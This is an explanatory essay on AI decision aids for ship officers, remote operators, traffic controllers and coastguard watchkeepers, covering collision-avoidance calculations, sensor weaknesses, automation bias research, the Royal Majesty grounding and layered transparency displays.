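# Layered transparency, uncertainty displays and automation bias in AI decision support for maritime operators

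## Maritime operators, their sensors and AI aids

A maritime decision aid is software that assesses the traffic around a vessel or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Its users are officers on ships' bridges, people who operate ships from shore, vessel traffic controllers, and navy or coastguard staff who watch an area for suspicious vessels. Operators sometimes follow the software's advice when it is wrong. One remedy is layered transparency, in which the system presents information in levels, from its advice down to the reasons, the uncertainty and the sensor data behind it.

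An officer might be alone on watch at night, on a ship heading due north at 12 knots. Another ship is 6.5 nautical miles away on the starboard bow, heading west at the same speed. A screen beside the radar displays a recommendation to turn 30 degrees to starboard. To decide whether to accept it, the officer needs to know at least whether the other ship is really where the screen shows it, how close the two ships will pass if neither acts, what the rules require, and whether the turn would bring the ship too close to another vessel.

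Two numbers answer the question of closeness. CPA (closest point of approach) is the distance at which two vessels will pass closest, and TCPA is the time until they do. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, then

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

Here the other ship is 4.8 miles east and 4.4 miles north of the officer's ship, and relative to it moves west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots. TCPA is 23 minutes and CPA is 0.28 miles, which is uncomfortably close for two merchant ships. If the officer makes the recommended turn at once, CPA grows to about 1.4 miles. Both formulas assume that neither ship changes course or speed again.

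The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) determine which ship must give way. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear and should, if it can, avoid passing ahead. The officer therefore has to act, normally by turning to starboard to pass behind the other ship. Under Rule 7, in the US inland wording given in FindLaw's *Risk of collision*, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change". In this encounter the bearing changes only from about 47 to about 49 degrees in ten minutes, so on a clear night the officer could confirm the danger with a compass and a watch, without a computer.

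Wärtsilä, a marine equipment maker, built an aid of this kind called Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM). Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, tested it with 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them final-year students, in simulated three-ship encounters with and without the aid. The researchers set its limits at a CPA of half a mile and a TCPA of 20 to 24 minutes, so AIM would have made a suggestion for the crossing above. The navigators liked AIM, especially a "play ahead" function that simulates a manoeuvre on the chart beforehand. They also called it a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it made its suggestions. They noticed that it worked out a solution for their own ship without considering what might happen between the other ships, so it does not answer the officer's last question.

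### Four operators and their decisions

The bridge officer decides whether, when and by how much to alter course or speed. Of the maritime operators, the bridge officer has the best independent evidence, because they can look out of the bridge windows.

A remote operator does similar work from a shore centre. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines a remote operator as a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from such a centre. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control, in which the operator steers in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors and steps in only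 when needed. In supervision the central decision is whether to take over. The operator must also judge whether the picture on the screen is still reliable, so the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) includes monitoring the link between centre and vessel in its *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025). Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, points out that remote operators lack the physical cues of being on board and so depend more heavily on the technology. Unlike an officer on board, a remote operator who doubts the display cannot step outside to check and can only consult another display.

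Vessel traffic controllers work for a Vessel Traffic Service (VTS), a shore station that informs ships by radio in busy or difficult waters. They do not steer the ships. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how controllers combine information from many screens and choose what to tell ships, and when. A single controller may have a ship dragging its anchor in one fjord and congested traffic in another, so the decision is largely about where to look first.

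A naval or coastguard surveillance watchkeeper compiles a picture of everything moving in an area and decides which vessels deserve a radio challenge, a patrol boat or an aircraft. Unlike a bridge officer, who can usually presume that other ships want to be seen, the watchkeeper has to consider that the vessel that matters most may be hiding. Coastal states already use Long-Range Identification and Tracking, a system through which governments receive regular position reports from ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency's safety committee approved amendments in May that would make the standard reports free to coastal states, partly to help against illegal shipping.

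### What each sensor measures

Most of a ship's picture of its surroundings at sea comes from five sources. Some measure the outside world and others pass on what somebody else has reported, a difference that a tidy display can easily hide.

| Source | What it supplies | Who made the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Range and bearing of anything that returns an echo | Own ship |
| Cameras, visible-light or infrared | Appearance and bearing of objects in view | Own ship |
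| GNSS (satellite positioning, of which GPS is one system) | Own ship's position | Own ship, from satellite signals |
| AIS (Automatic Identification System) | Other ships' identity, position, course and speed | The other ship, which broadcasts it by radio |
| Electronic chart (ECDIS) | Depths and hazards, with the other sources drawn on top | Nobody on board; it displays stored and incoming data |

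Radar detects other vessels without their cooperation but does not identify them. AIS supplies a vessel's name and a position that normally comes from its own GNSS receiver. If that receiver is wrong, or someone on board has falsified the message, every AIS display within range will repeat the error. A vessel may also be nearby without appearing on AIS. *Not all ships carry AIS*, a page from a Furuno equipment manual, warns officers that leisure craft, fishing boats and warships may not have AIS, and that a master may switch it off on professional judgement.

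GNSS deserves particular suspicion because it fixes the officer's own ship on the chart and usually also supplies the AIS positions of other ships. An aid that runs on AIS and GNSS therefore has two inputs with a common weakness, and agreement between them is poor evidence that either is right. The AIM trial used such an aid. Aylward and colleagues fed it compass, speed log, GPS and AIS data because, for technical reasons, they could not connect the radar. They acknowledged that this did not comply with the COLREGs but judged it acceptable in a simulation without wind or current. That seems fair for a study of what navigators think of an aid, but the trial does not show how the navigators would have coped with a false AIS position.

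### From sensor to advice

The data pass through several stages between the antenna and the recommendation. First, the system groups raw detections into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position and motion. To form a track, the software must determine which echoes belong together over time and whether a radar echo and an AIS report come from the same ship. Engineers call this combining of sources sensor fusion. It can mistakenly merge two vessels into one track or split one vessel into two.

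The software then assesses each track. It calculates CPA and TCPA, compares them with limits set by a person, and may classify the encounter under the COLREGs as head-on, crossing or overtaking. A surveillance system instead compares the track with what is normal for the area. Finally, the software recommends a new course, a new speed or querying a vessel. AIM covered this whole chain and left the navigator to carry out the advice.

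Errors pass from one step of the chain to the next and become harder to see. Suppose, in the crossing above, that the other ship's AIS puts it 0.4 miles too far south. The same formulas now give a CPA of 0.57 miles instead of 0.28. With a half-mile limit, an aid that relied on AIS alone would calculate correctly and still give no warning. The only sign of the error would be in the sensor data, where the radar echo would sit 0.4 miles from the AIS symbol, and an officer who looked only at the advice would miss it.

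### Situation awareness, sensemaking and automation bias

Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The officer in the example has it after noticing the other ship, recognising that it is crossing from starboard, and foreseeing that the two will pass within 0.3 miles of each other in 23 minutes. The IMO uses nearly the same definition in the MASS Code.

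Sensemaking is the work of building, questioning and revising an account that fits the evidence. Praetorius and colleagues describe a grounding near Gothenburg that shows how this work can stop too early. On 14 July 2009 the crew of the chemical tanker Maria M told the traffic service that they would enter the monitored area in about 30 minutes. At 22:06 the controller plotted a radar track that was moving oddly and had no AIS data, and he took it for a fishing vessel. Roughly half an hour later the tanker's crew reported that they had run aground just outside the service's area. The investigators found several causes, including the crew's poor knowledge of their own bridge equipment, but they also concluded that the controller should have reacted to the information he had. Everything he needed to identify the tanker was on his screens or had come over his radio. His first explanation was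 plausible, and nothing in the system prompted him to check whether the track was the tanker he was expecting.

As far as the account goes, nobody set out to mislead that controller. Conditions are contested when someone deliberately jams, falsifies or hides the information that operators use. For example, a smuggler might broadcast a false AIS position to deceive the coastguard, or a transmitter might drown out GPS for every ship nearby.

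Automation bias is relying on a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, an opinion piece by Tsipursky from November 2026, gives a good test case in which an AI watchkeeping tool flags a contact as routine but a junior officer's independent observation suggests otherwise. An officer who accepts the flag without weighing that observation shows the bias. The bias can lead to a commission error, which is following an aid's wrong advice, for instance by turning to avoid a ship that exists only in a falsified AIS message and thereby closing on a real one. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as would happen to an officer who trusted the silent display in the 0.57-mile case. Omission errors often lengthen detection delay, the time from the start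 of an anomaly until the operator recognises it.

Ignoring every recommendation is no better, because the officer gains nothing from the aid and will sometimes reject good advice. Designers want calibrated reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Early impressions may have a large effect on reliance. In the AIM trial, navigators who met a poor suggestion near the start tended to dismiss the aid altogether, while those whose own plans matched its first suggestions seemed more tolerant of mismatches later. Neither reaction depends on whether the current suggestion is good. These findings come from interviews and observation, without measured error rates.

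### Transparency and explanation

It helps to distinguish transparency from explanation, although writers on the subject often use the two words interchangeably. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat explainable AI and "automation transparency" as names for the same thing. Transparency concerns what the system perceives and does, including which sensors feed it, which tracks it holds, what it assumes about other ships and which step it is carrying out. An example is "Position from AIS only; no radar match." Explanation concerns why the system reached a particular result, as in "Turn to starboard, because this ship is crossing from starboard and will pass within 0.3 miles."

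An aid can offer either without the other. The explanation just quoted could be correct about the system's inputs but wrong about the situation at sea, and only the line about AIS would alert the officer to that possibility. A screen full of sensor readings may not tell the officer why the aid recommends a turn rather than a reduction in speed.

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed mariners using an aid of the first sort. Respondents saw still images of two collision-avoidance situations, then saw them again with a mock assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Most of the 66 people who finished the survey disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. They had little reason to change their plans, because the assistant's decisions were always correct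 and they had mostly judged the situations correctly themselves. In written comments, respondents worried about faulty sensors, jamming and GPS spoofing (the transmission of false satellite signals), none of which the speed and rudder scores could have revealed.

The MASS Code calls in general terms for transparency in system operations and decision-making, and for software that is "transparent and explainable" throughout its life. More concretely, crew and remote operators should be able to interpret system outputs, verify that the system's decisions are appropriate, and override them. Its alert requirements come close to a layered design, since the operator should be able to call up at least the cause of an alarm and related information. The Code leaves designers to decide how much to show and in what form.

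### Aids in service and prototypes in 2026

Bridge aids are in commercial use. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, a trade-press article from September 2026, reports that the shipowner Seaspan expanded its use of the watchkeeping assistant Orca AI from limited trials to 100 ships. Torsten Pedersen, who was involved in that rollout, credits it with immediate safety improvements, but these came from managers who analysed recorded manoeuvres and gave captains feedback afterwards, which differs from an officer weighing a live alert at night. Reiner (2026), in *AI at Sea*, includes bridge decision support among the uses that have moved beyond trials, while asking where the evidence still lags behind the marketing.

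Praetorius and colleagues designed an early prototype of a digital assistant for traffic controllers. It shows small message windows, for example to report that a vessel has lost its AIS signal and to give an estimated position. The prototype had no working automation, so the researchers triggered the messages by hand from another computer. The four Swedish controllers who tried it found the messages relevant, but they did not always agree with its suggestions or understand what information they were based on. One controller was busy with a ship that was dragging its anchor when he received a reminder that he had not looked at another area for 20 minutes.

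Remotely controlled and crewless ships are still rare, although trials are multiplying. The voluntary MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026, and IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Even leaving a bridge empty on quiet ocean passages was still at the concept-study stage in June (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). The Code excludes warships, and under it enhanced automation alone does not make a ship autonomous. Many of the advisory aids now being installed on ordinary bridges will therefore probably fall outside its transparency requirements.

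## How reliance on an aid leads to missed and late detections

The rules leave designers to decide what an aid displays. A good basis for that choice is a list of the ways the aid could mislead its user, written before anyone designs the display. Engineers already have a method for the technical half of the list, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through a system part by part, ask how each part could fail and trace the consequences. When a person makes the final decision, the list also has to cover what that person would see, what mistake they would probably make, and which check would expose the fault. Predicting the mistake requires some knowledge of the errors people make when using aids.

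### The first experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in the 1990s, mainly with aviation in mind. They wanted to know whether having an aid makes people miss more, or whether people are just as inattentive without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

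Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the omission errors came from having the aid. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the correct information was on the same screen.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. Designers should therefore be wary of questionnaires in which operators report healthy scepticism, since sceptical people may still not check.

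### Why operators stop checking

Checking an aid's output takes effort. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults. To check a diagnosis, participants had to click on hidden readings, which then appeared for only ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, and participants had two other tasks to do at the same time. On a ship, checking may mean walking to another console.

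Checking a reliable aid also rarely turns up an error. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 recommendations and a proper check takes 20 seconds. An officer who checks every recommendation will spend more than an hour on checks for each error found. Skipping most checks can therefore seem reasonable, which is part of the problem. As automation becomes more reliable, its operators pay less attention to it and become less able to step in when it fails. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) call this the "automation conundrum" in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*.

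Operators who rely on an aid can miss faults because their attention goes to other work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brings together research on operators who monitor automation too little and research on people who follow bad advice. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, an officer who misses a fault need not be lazy or credulous. While talking to a pilot station on the radio, the officer may have stopped checking the display that seemed least likely to need it.

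Finally, advice affects how people read the evidence that comes after it. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people can arrive at a commission error in three ways:

- They do not look at all the information that would test the advice.
- They look, notice a contradiction and decide to believe the aid anyway.
- They look at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

Incomplete checking seems to be the most common reason people accept a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier studies with the same simulation, in which most participants who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything accepted it. A layered display that puts the evidence one click away may therefore not help an officer who never opens it. But an officer who looks at the evidence without taking it in needs the contradiction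 to be more conspicuous, rather than more data.

It is less clear whether an aid that recommends an action is more dangerous than one that only describes the situation. Manzey and colleagues cite a study of pilots in icing conditions in which wrong information hurt performance more when the aid also recommended a response. In their own first experiment, with 56 engineering students, automation bias was about the same regardless of how much of the work the aid did, so I would not assume that removing the recommendation from a bridge display removes the bias.

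### Too little reliance

Participants in the earlier simulation studies checked more carefully if they had seen the aid fail during training, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than good experience did. Including failures in training could therefore reduce overreliance, but seeing an aid fail can also lead people to reject it, as it did with the navigators who dismissed AIM after one poor suggestion. Parasuraman and Riley use the word misuse for relying on automation too much and disuse for neglecting it when it would help.

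Skitka's results show that disuse of an aid can lead to more errors. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students without it made about 16 errors and students with it about 5. On the 12 events where the aid failed, the unaided students made almost no errors and the aided ones about 6. The aid therefore prevented roughly 11 errors and caused roughly 6, so it was worth having unless the errors it caused were nearly twice as harmful as those it prevented. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. At sea the harm could easily differ by more than that, because an officer who is a little slow to notice an ordinary crossing usually has time to recover, but one who doesn't notice the ship drifting towards a shoal may not.

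### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. The sea was calm and visibility was at least ten miles. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is an unusually clear account of how operators can miss a fault for more than a day.

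The fault was a loose GPS antenna cable, which began to separate from its connector about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. By 13:12 on 9 June, the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. It switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed without allowing for wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship west.

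The receiver did give a one-second warning chirp, and its small screen then displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that marker. The map on the console therefore looked the same as it did with good satellite data, and showed the ship on its planned track.

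The autopilot had an alarm that might have alerted the officers to the problem. It sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. But once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. Earlier GPS interruptions had usually set off this alarm and made the map jump about. The officers had apparently learned to rely on those signs as their main warning instead of reading the receiver's status.

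The officers had plenty of independent evidence of the ship's position. Loran-C, a positioning system that used radio stations on land, was working and had the correct position when the ship grounded, but the officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably about 14 miles off track, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The hourly positions on the paper chart could not expose the error because the officers copied them from the GPS receiver, so they always matched the map. Each time, an officer read the coordinates from a screen that also displayed "SOL" and "DR", and all of them testified that they had not seen those letters. They seem to have looked at the screen without taking in everything it showed.

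At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he accepted it as the entrance buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes and happened to appear at the expected time and bearing.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". He had set the radar to a range of 6 miles, but at 12 miles it would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm could have warned him perhaps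 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, its harbour setting. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship grounded at 22:25.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by poor training, deficiencies in the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. Automation bias alone does not explain why the second officer told the master he had seen a buoy when he had not. This was also dishonest, and it took away the master's best chance of discovering the error.

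### Four intervals of detection delay

About 33 hours passed between the loss of the satellites and the grounding. To see where a display could have saved time, it helps to split detection delay into four intervals:

detection delay = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂) + (*t*₄ − *t*₃)

An anomaly starts at *t*₀, becomes measurable at *t*₁ and appears on a display at *t*₂. The operator looks at it at *t*₃ and accepts that something is wrong at *t*₄.

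The lost signal was measurable at once, but the position error became measurable only as it grew. It reached 17 miles in 33 hours, an average drift of about half a knot. Near Bermuda, the officers expected GPS and Loran-C to differ by up to a mile anyway, so the drift would have taken roughly two hours to stand out. Continuously comparing independent sources and plotting the difference over time could shorten this delay, because a steady trend shows up before the difference crosses an alarm limit. Tightening the limit also shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

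The receiver displayed its change of mode immediately, but the console never did. Attaching a status label to the data would help, because every screen that uses a position would then also show how the system obtained it. In this case, "Position: dead reckoning, no satellites since 13:12" on the map would have been enough.

A status display doesn't help until the operator looks at it. The receiver showed the status for 33 hours in a room the officers visited every hour. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and repeater displays within sight of the console. Both should help, provided such alarms are rare, because officers who silence one every few minutes will soon do it without reading it.

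A display probably has the least control over how long an operator takes to accept conflicting evidence. The second officer had reports of unfamiliar lights nearly two hours before the grounding and explained them away or ignored them. A display can make this harder by placing the conflicting evidence side by side and stating the size of the conflict, for example "GPS and Loran-C positions differ by 15 miles." It could also suggest a quick test, such as a longer radar range. In *Investigating Challenges in Decision Support Systems for Energy-Efficient Ship Operation*, Schwarz, Zoubir and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that showing data quality and processing steps would help counter automation bias, though they drew this lesson from designing a prototype and did not measure the effect.

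### A failure list for a bridge aid

The NTSB thought an FMEA of the Royal Majesty's bridge would probably have revealed its weaknesses. The same exercise works for a present-day collision-avoidance aid. Suppose the aid combines radar, AIS, GNSS, a gyrocompass (for the ship's heading) and a speed log, and recommends a turn when CPA falls below half a mile. The designer works through the chain from sensors to advice, including the settings people enter, and writes down one fault at a time.

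If the gyrocompass reads 5 degrees wrong, the radar picture rotates by 5 degrees, and the echo of a ship 6.5 miles away moves by nearly 0.6 miles while its AIS symbol stays in place. The software may then fail to match the two and display two ships, and the officer may manoeuvre to avoid one that does not exist. Checking the heading on another screen would not reveal the error if that screen uses the same gyrocompass. The magnetic compass is independent, so it goes in the last column. The designer should test every proposed check for this independence, since the Royal Majesty's position alarm and hourly chart fixes would both have failed the test.

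| Fault | Visible sign | Likely human error | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS receiver loses the satellites and continues by dead reckoning | A mode label changes; the ship appears to stay on track | Omission: the officer does not notice the drift | Radar range and bearing of a charted landmark; measured depth against the chart |
| Another ship's AIS position is 0.4 miles wrong, by accident or by design | The radar echo lies beside the AIS symbol | Omission: the officer trusts the absence of a warning | CPA from radar alone; repeated compass bearings |
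| Gyrocompass reads 5 degrees wrong | All echoes are rotated the same way from their AIS symbols | Commission: the officer turns to avoid a duplicate ship | Gyrocompass against magnetic compass |
| Software merges two vessels into one track | One symbol covers two echoes | Commission: the officer turns towards the hidden vessel | Unprocessed radar picture; a look out of the window |
| A small boat has no AIS and a weak radar echo | None, or an echo that comes and goes | Omission: the officer takes an empty screen for empty water | Lookout; infrared camera |
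| Someone leaves the CPA limit at a low harbour value | A number in a settings menu | Omission: the officer waits for a warning that comes too late | Reading the CPA itself; confirming limits at each change of watch |
| The advice assumes that a third ship will hold its course | None on the line of advice | Commission: the officer turns into the third ship's path | Simulating the turn with the third ship also manoeuvring |
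| Waves cause repeated false warnings | Warnings without a steady echo | Disuse: the officer dismisses a warning about a real boat | Watching the echo over several radar sweeps; lookout |

The small boat is the hardest case because the aid may have no data about it to show in any layer of the display. The designer can add a sensor or state on the screen what the aid cannot detect, but on many nights someone will still have to look out of the window to check.

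## Deciding what information belongs in each layer

Every check in the failure list needs information, such as a CPA from radar alone or a second compass reading. The officer can't test the recommendation without this information, but putting all of it on one screen will bury the recommendation. Layers are a compromise in which the designer works out what the operator needs to know, sorts it by stage of processing, and decides what stays on the screen and what opens on request.

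### Starting from the operator's task

Koen van de Merwe, of the Norwegian ship-certification company DNV, has probably done the most detailed work on this for collision avoidance. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he used goal-directed task analysis, in which the analyst starts from the goals of a job, works out which decisions each goal requires, and lists the information needed for each decision. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and studied the COLREGs. He also used written procedures and case studies, and experts checked the results in workshops, according to his slides for a 2023 talk, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*.

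For the crossing described at the start, such an analysis would include passing the other ship safely as one goal. To decide whether there is a risk of collision, the officer needs the CPA, the TCPA and the trend in the compass bearing. To decide who gives way, the officer needs the other ship's type and the direction it is coming from. To choose a manoeuvre, the officer also needs information such as the depth of water, the positions of other vessels and how quickly the officer's own ship turns.

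Van de Merwe described how navigators avoid collisions themselves, and then how the job changes when they supervise an automatic system that does it for them. The supervisor needs all the information a navigator needs, and also the system's version of that information. For example, an officer who can see a fishing boat through the window still has to find out whether the system has detected it. Van de Merwe studied systems that steer the ship while a person supervises, whereas a decision aid leaves the steering to the officer. Most of the same information should still be needed, because in both cases a person has to judge a manoeuvre that software chose.

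However, the list has no order of priority. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues point out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that a task analysis does not determine how much of the information to disclose, or when. They expect that showing all of it at once would overload the supervisor, and that showing only a few isolated items would not give a full picture of the system's reasoning.

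### Two schemes for sorting the information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed a scheme at the US Army Research Laboratory for software agents that help to control robots and vehicles. Their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels, which follow the three parts of situation awareness:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
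- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in its predictions.

Chen and colleagues think a display can skip levels of transparency, even though in the theory of situation awareness each level builds on the one before. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3). On a bridge, that might be "Turn to starboard; pass at 1.4 miles." Chen and colleagues also do not expect transparency to increase trust, since an operator who can see that an aid is unreliable should trust it less.

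The other scheme comes from a paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who divided information processing into four stages to help engineers decide which parts of a job to automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) used these stages to organise what an automatic system should disclose. In van de Merwe's slides, the adapted stages are condition detection, which produces a set of detected objects; condition analysis, which produces a picture of the risks; action planning, which produces a planned action; and action control, which carries the action out.

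The system works through the stages in that order, but the supervisor sees them in roughly the reverse order. Van de Merwe and colleagues reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The minimum display therefore shows the planned action. The next layer adds the analysis behind it, and the last adds the input data.

Applied to the crossing, the two schemes would sort the information roughly as follows.

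| Item | SAT level | Adapted stage |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn 30° to starboard" | 1 | Action planning |
| "Crossing from starboard, so own ship gives way" | 2 | Condition analysis |
| "CPA 0.28 miles if neither ship acts" | 3 | Condition analysis |
| "CPA 1.4 miles after the turn" | 3 | Action planning |
| "Position from AIS only; no radar match" | Unclear | Condition detection |
| "Turning: heading 012°, planned 030°" | 1 | Action control |

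The adapted stages seem the better basis for a ship whose sensors may be wrong, because they include a definite place for sensor data. In the SAT model, "Position from AIS only" could be part of the agent's state, a constraint on its reasoning or a source of uncertainty, so a designer could easily leave it out of all three levels. But none of the four stages is specifically about uncertainty, which can arise in all of them. A designer can combine the stages with the SAT model by using the stages as layers and asking, for each layer, what the system predicts and with what confidence.

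### The crossing, layer by layer

Suppose that, besides the crossing ship (A), a small vessel (B) lies stopped 3.2 miles away, about 18 degrees to starboard of the officer's course. A layered display might then read as follows.

| Layer | What the officer would see |
|---|---|
| Planned action | "Give way to A. Turn 30° to starboard, to 030°, now. Pass behind A at 1.4 miles in 18 minutes. Resume 000° in 20 minutes." |
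| Risk picture | "A is crossing from starboard. Without a turn, CPA is 0.28 miles in 23 minutes (limit 0.50). B is stopped. The turn reduces CPA with B from 1.0 to 0.6 miles. Assumes that A keeps its course and speed and that B stays stopped." |
| Detected objects | "A: radar and AIS agree within 0.1 miles. B: radar and infrared camera; no AIS. Own position: GNSS, matches radar fix on the lighthouse. Gyrocompass and magnetic compass agree within 1°." |
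| Action control, once the turn begins | "Turning to starboard. Heading 012°, planned 030°." |

Graphics can convey much of this. In the design that van de Merwe and colleagues drew on a radar screen, the first layer shows the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps, with "GW" beside it for "give way". The second layer colours the ship on a collision course red and any other ship that the system took into account when choosing the manoeuvre orange. A ring around the officer's own ship shows where it is free to manoeuvre. The third layer marks every object the system has detected, including those it classifies as harmless, and adds the status of the sensors. An officer could use this layer to check whether the system had missed a boat.

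The first line of the table is enough to act on, but it leaves out an assumption the officer ought to know about. The turn takes the ship closer to B, and the 0.6 miles depends on B staying where it is. If B gets under way eastwards at only 3 knots as the turn begins, its CPA falls to about 0.1 miles. The assumption appears only in the second layer, which the officer has no particular reason to open because the advice looks complete. "Assumes B stays stopped" should therefore go on the first layer.

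In the earlier case, A's AIS position is 0.4 miles too far south and an aid that relies on AIS gives no warning. The first layer is blank, so the officer has no reason to open the third, where the radar echo and the AIS symbol do not match. The display should show this conflict in the first layer automatically: "A: sensors disagree. CPA 0.28 miles by radar, 0.57 by AIS."

These two cases suggest a rule for the third step of the procedure. An item should stay visible if the officer needs it to act, or if it could change the decision and the officer would not know to look for it. Everything else can open on request. By this rule, the CPA limit also belongs on the first layer, because an officer waiting for a warning will not think to open a settings menu.

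### What navigators gained from the layers

The main test of the adapted stages is an experiment with 34 navigators by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024). The navigators had to interpret what an automatic collision and grounding avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. The traffic was either simple or complex, and the display had one of four transparency levels, which differed in how much they disclosed about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

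Situation awareness improved as transparency increased, and mental workload did not rise. But the navigators took longer to grasp the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also included its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced situation awareness, increased workload and slowed the navigators down at every level of transparency, except that they still understood the system's reasoning well when the display was more transparent.

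It is a little surprising that workload did not rise. Chen and colleagues expected it to increase with the amount of information, because the operator has more to read. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe and two colleagues, found mixed results elsewhere. Perhaps some of the burden appeared as extra time instead. In the crossing, with 23 minutes until the closest approach, an officer has time to read more. In a narrow channel with two minutes left, the same delay could leave no room to manoeuvre, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful in time-critical uses.

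The experiment measured how well navigators understood the system, not whether they would have rejected a bad manoeuvre. The 70 traffic situations the team prepared as groundwork also included no bad weather or technical failures, and never more than one ship on a collision course at a time. A sensor layer has no faults to reveal when the sensors always work, so its value in contested conditions remains largely untested.

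Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They built layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, each showing a different aspect of what the system was doing, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with a standard technique, pausing the simulation to question participants about it. The layers improved some parts of situation awareness but not all. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, much as the navigators in the AIM trial liked "play ahead".

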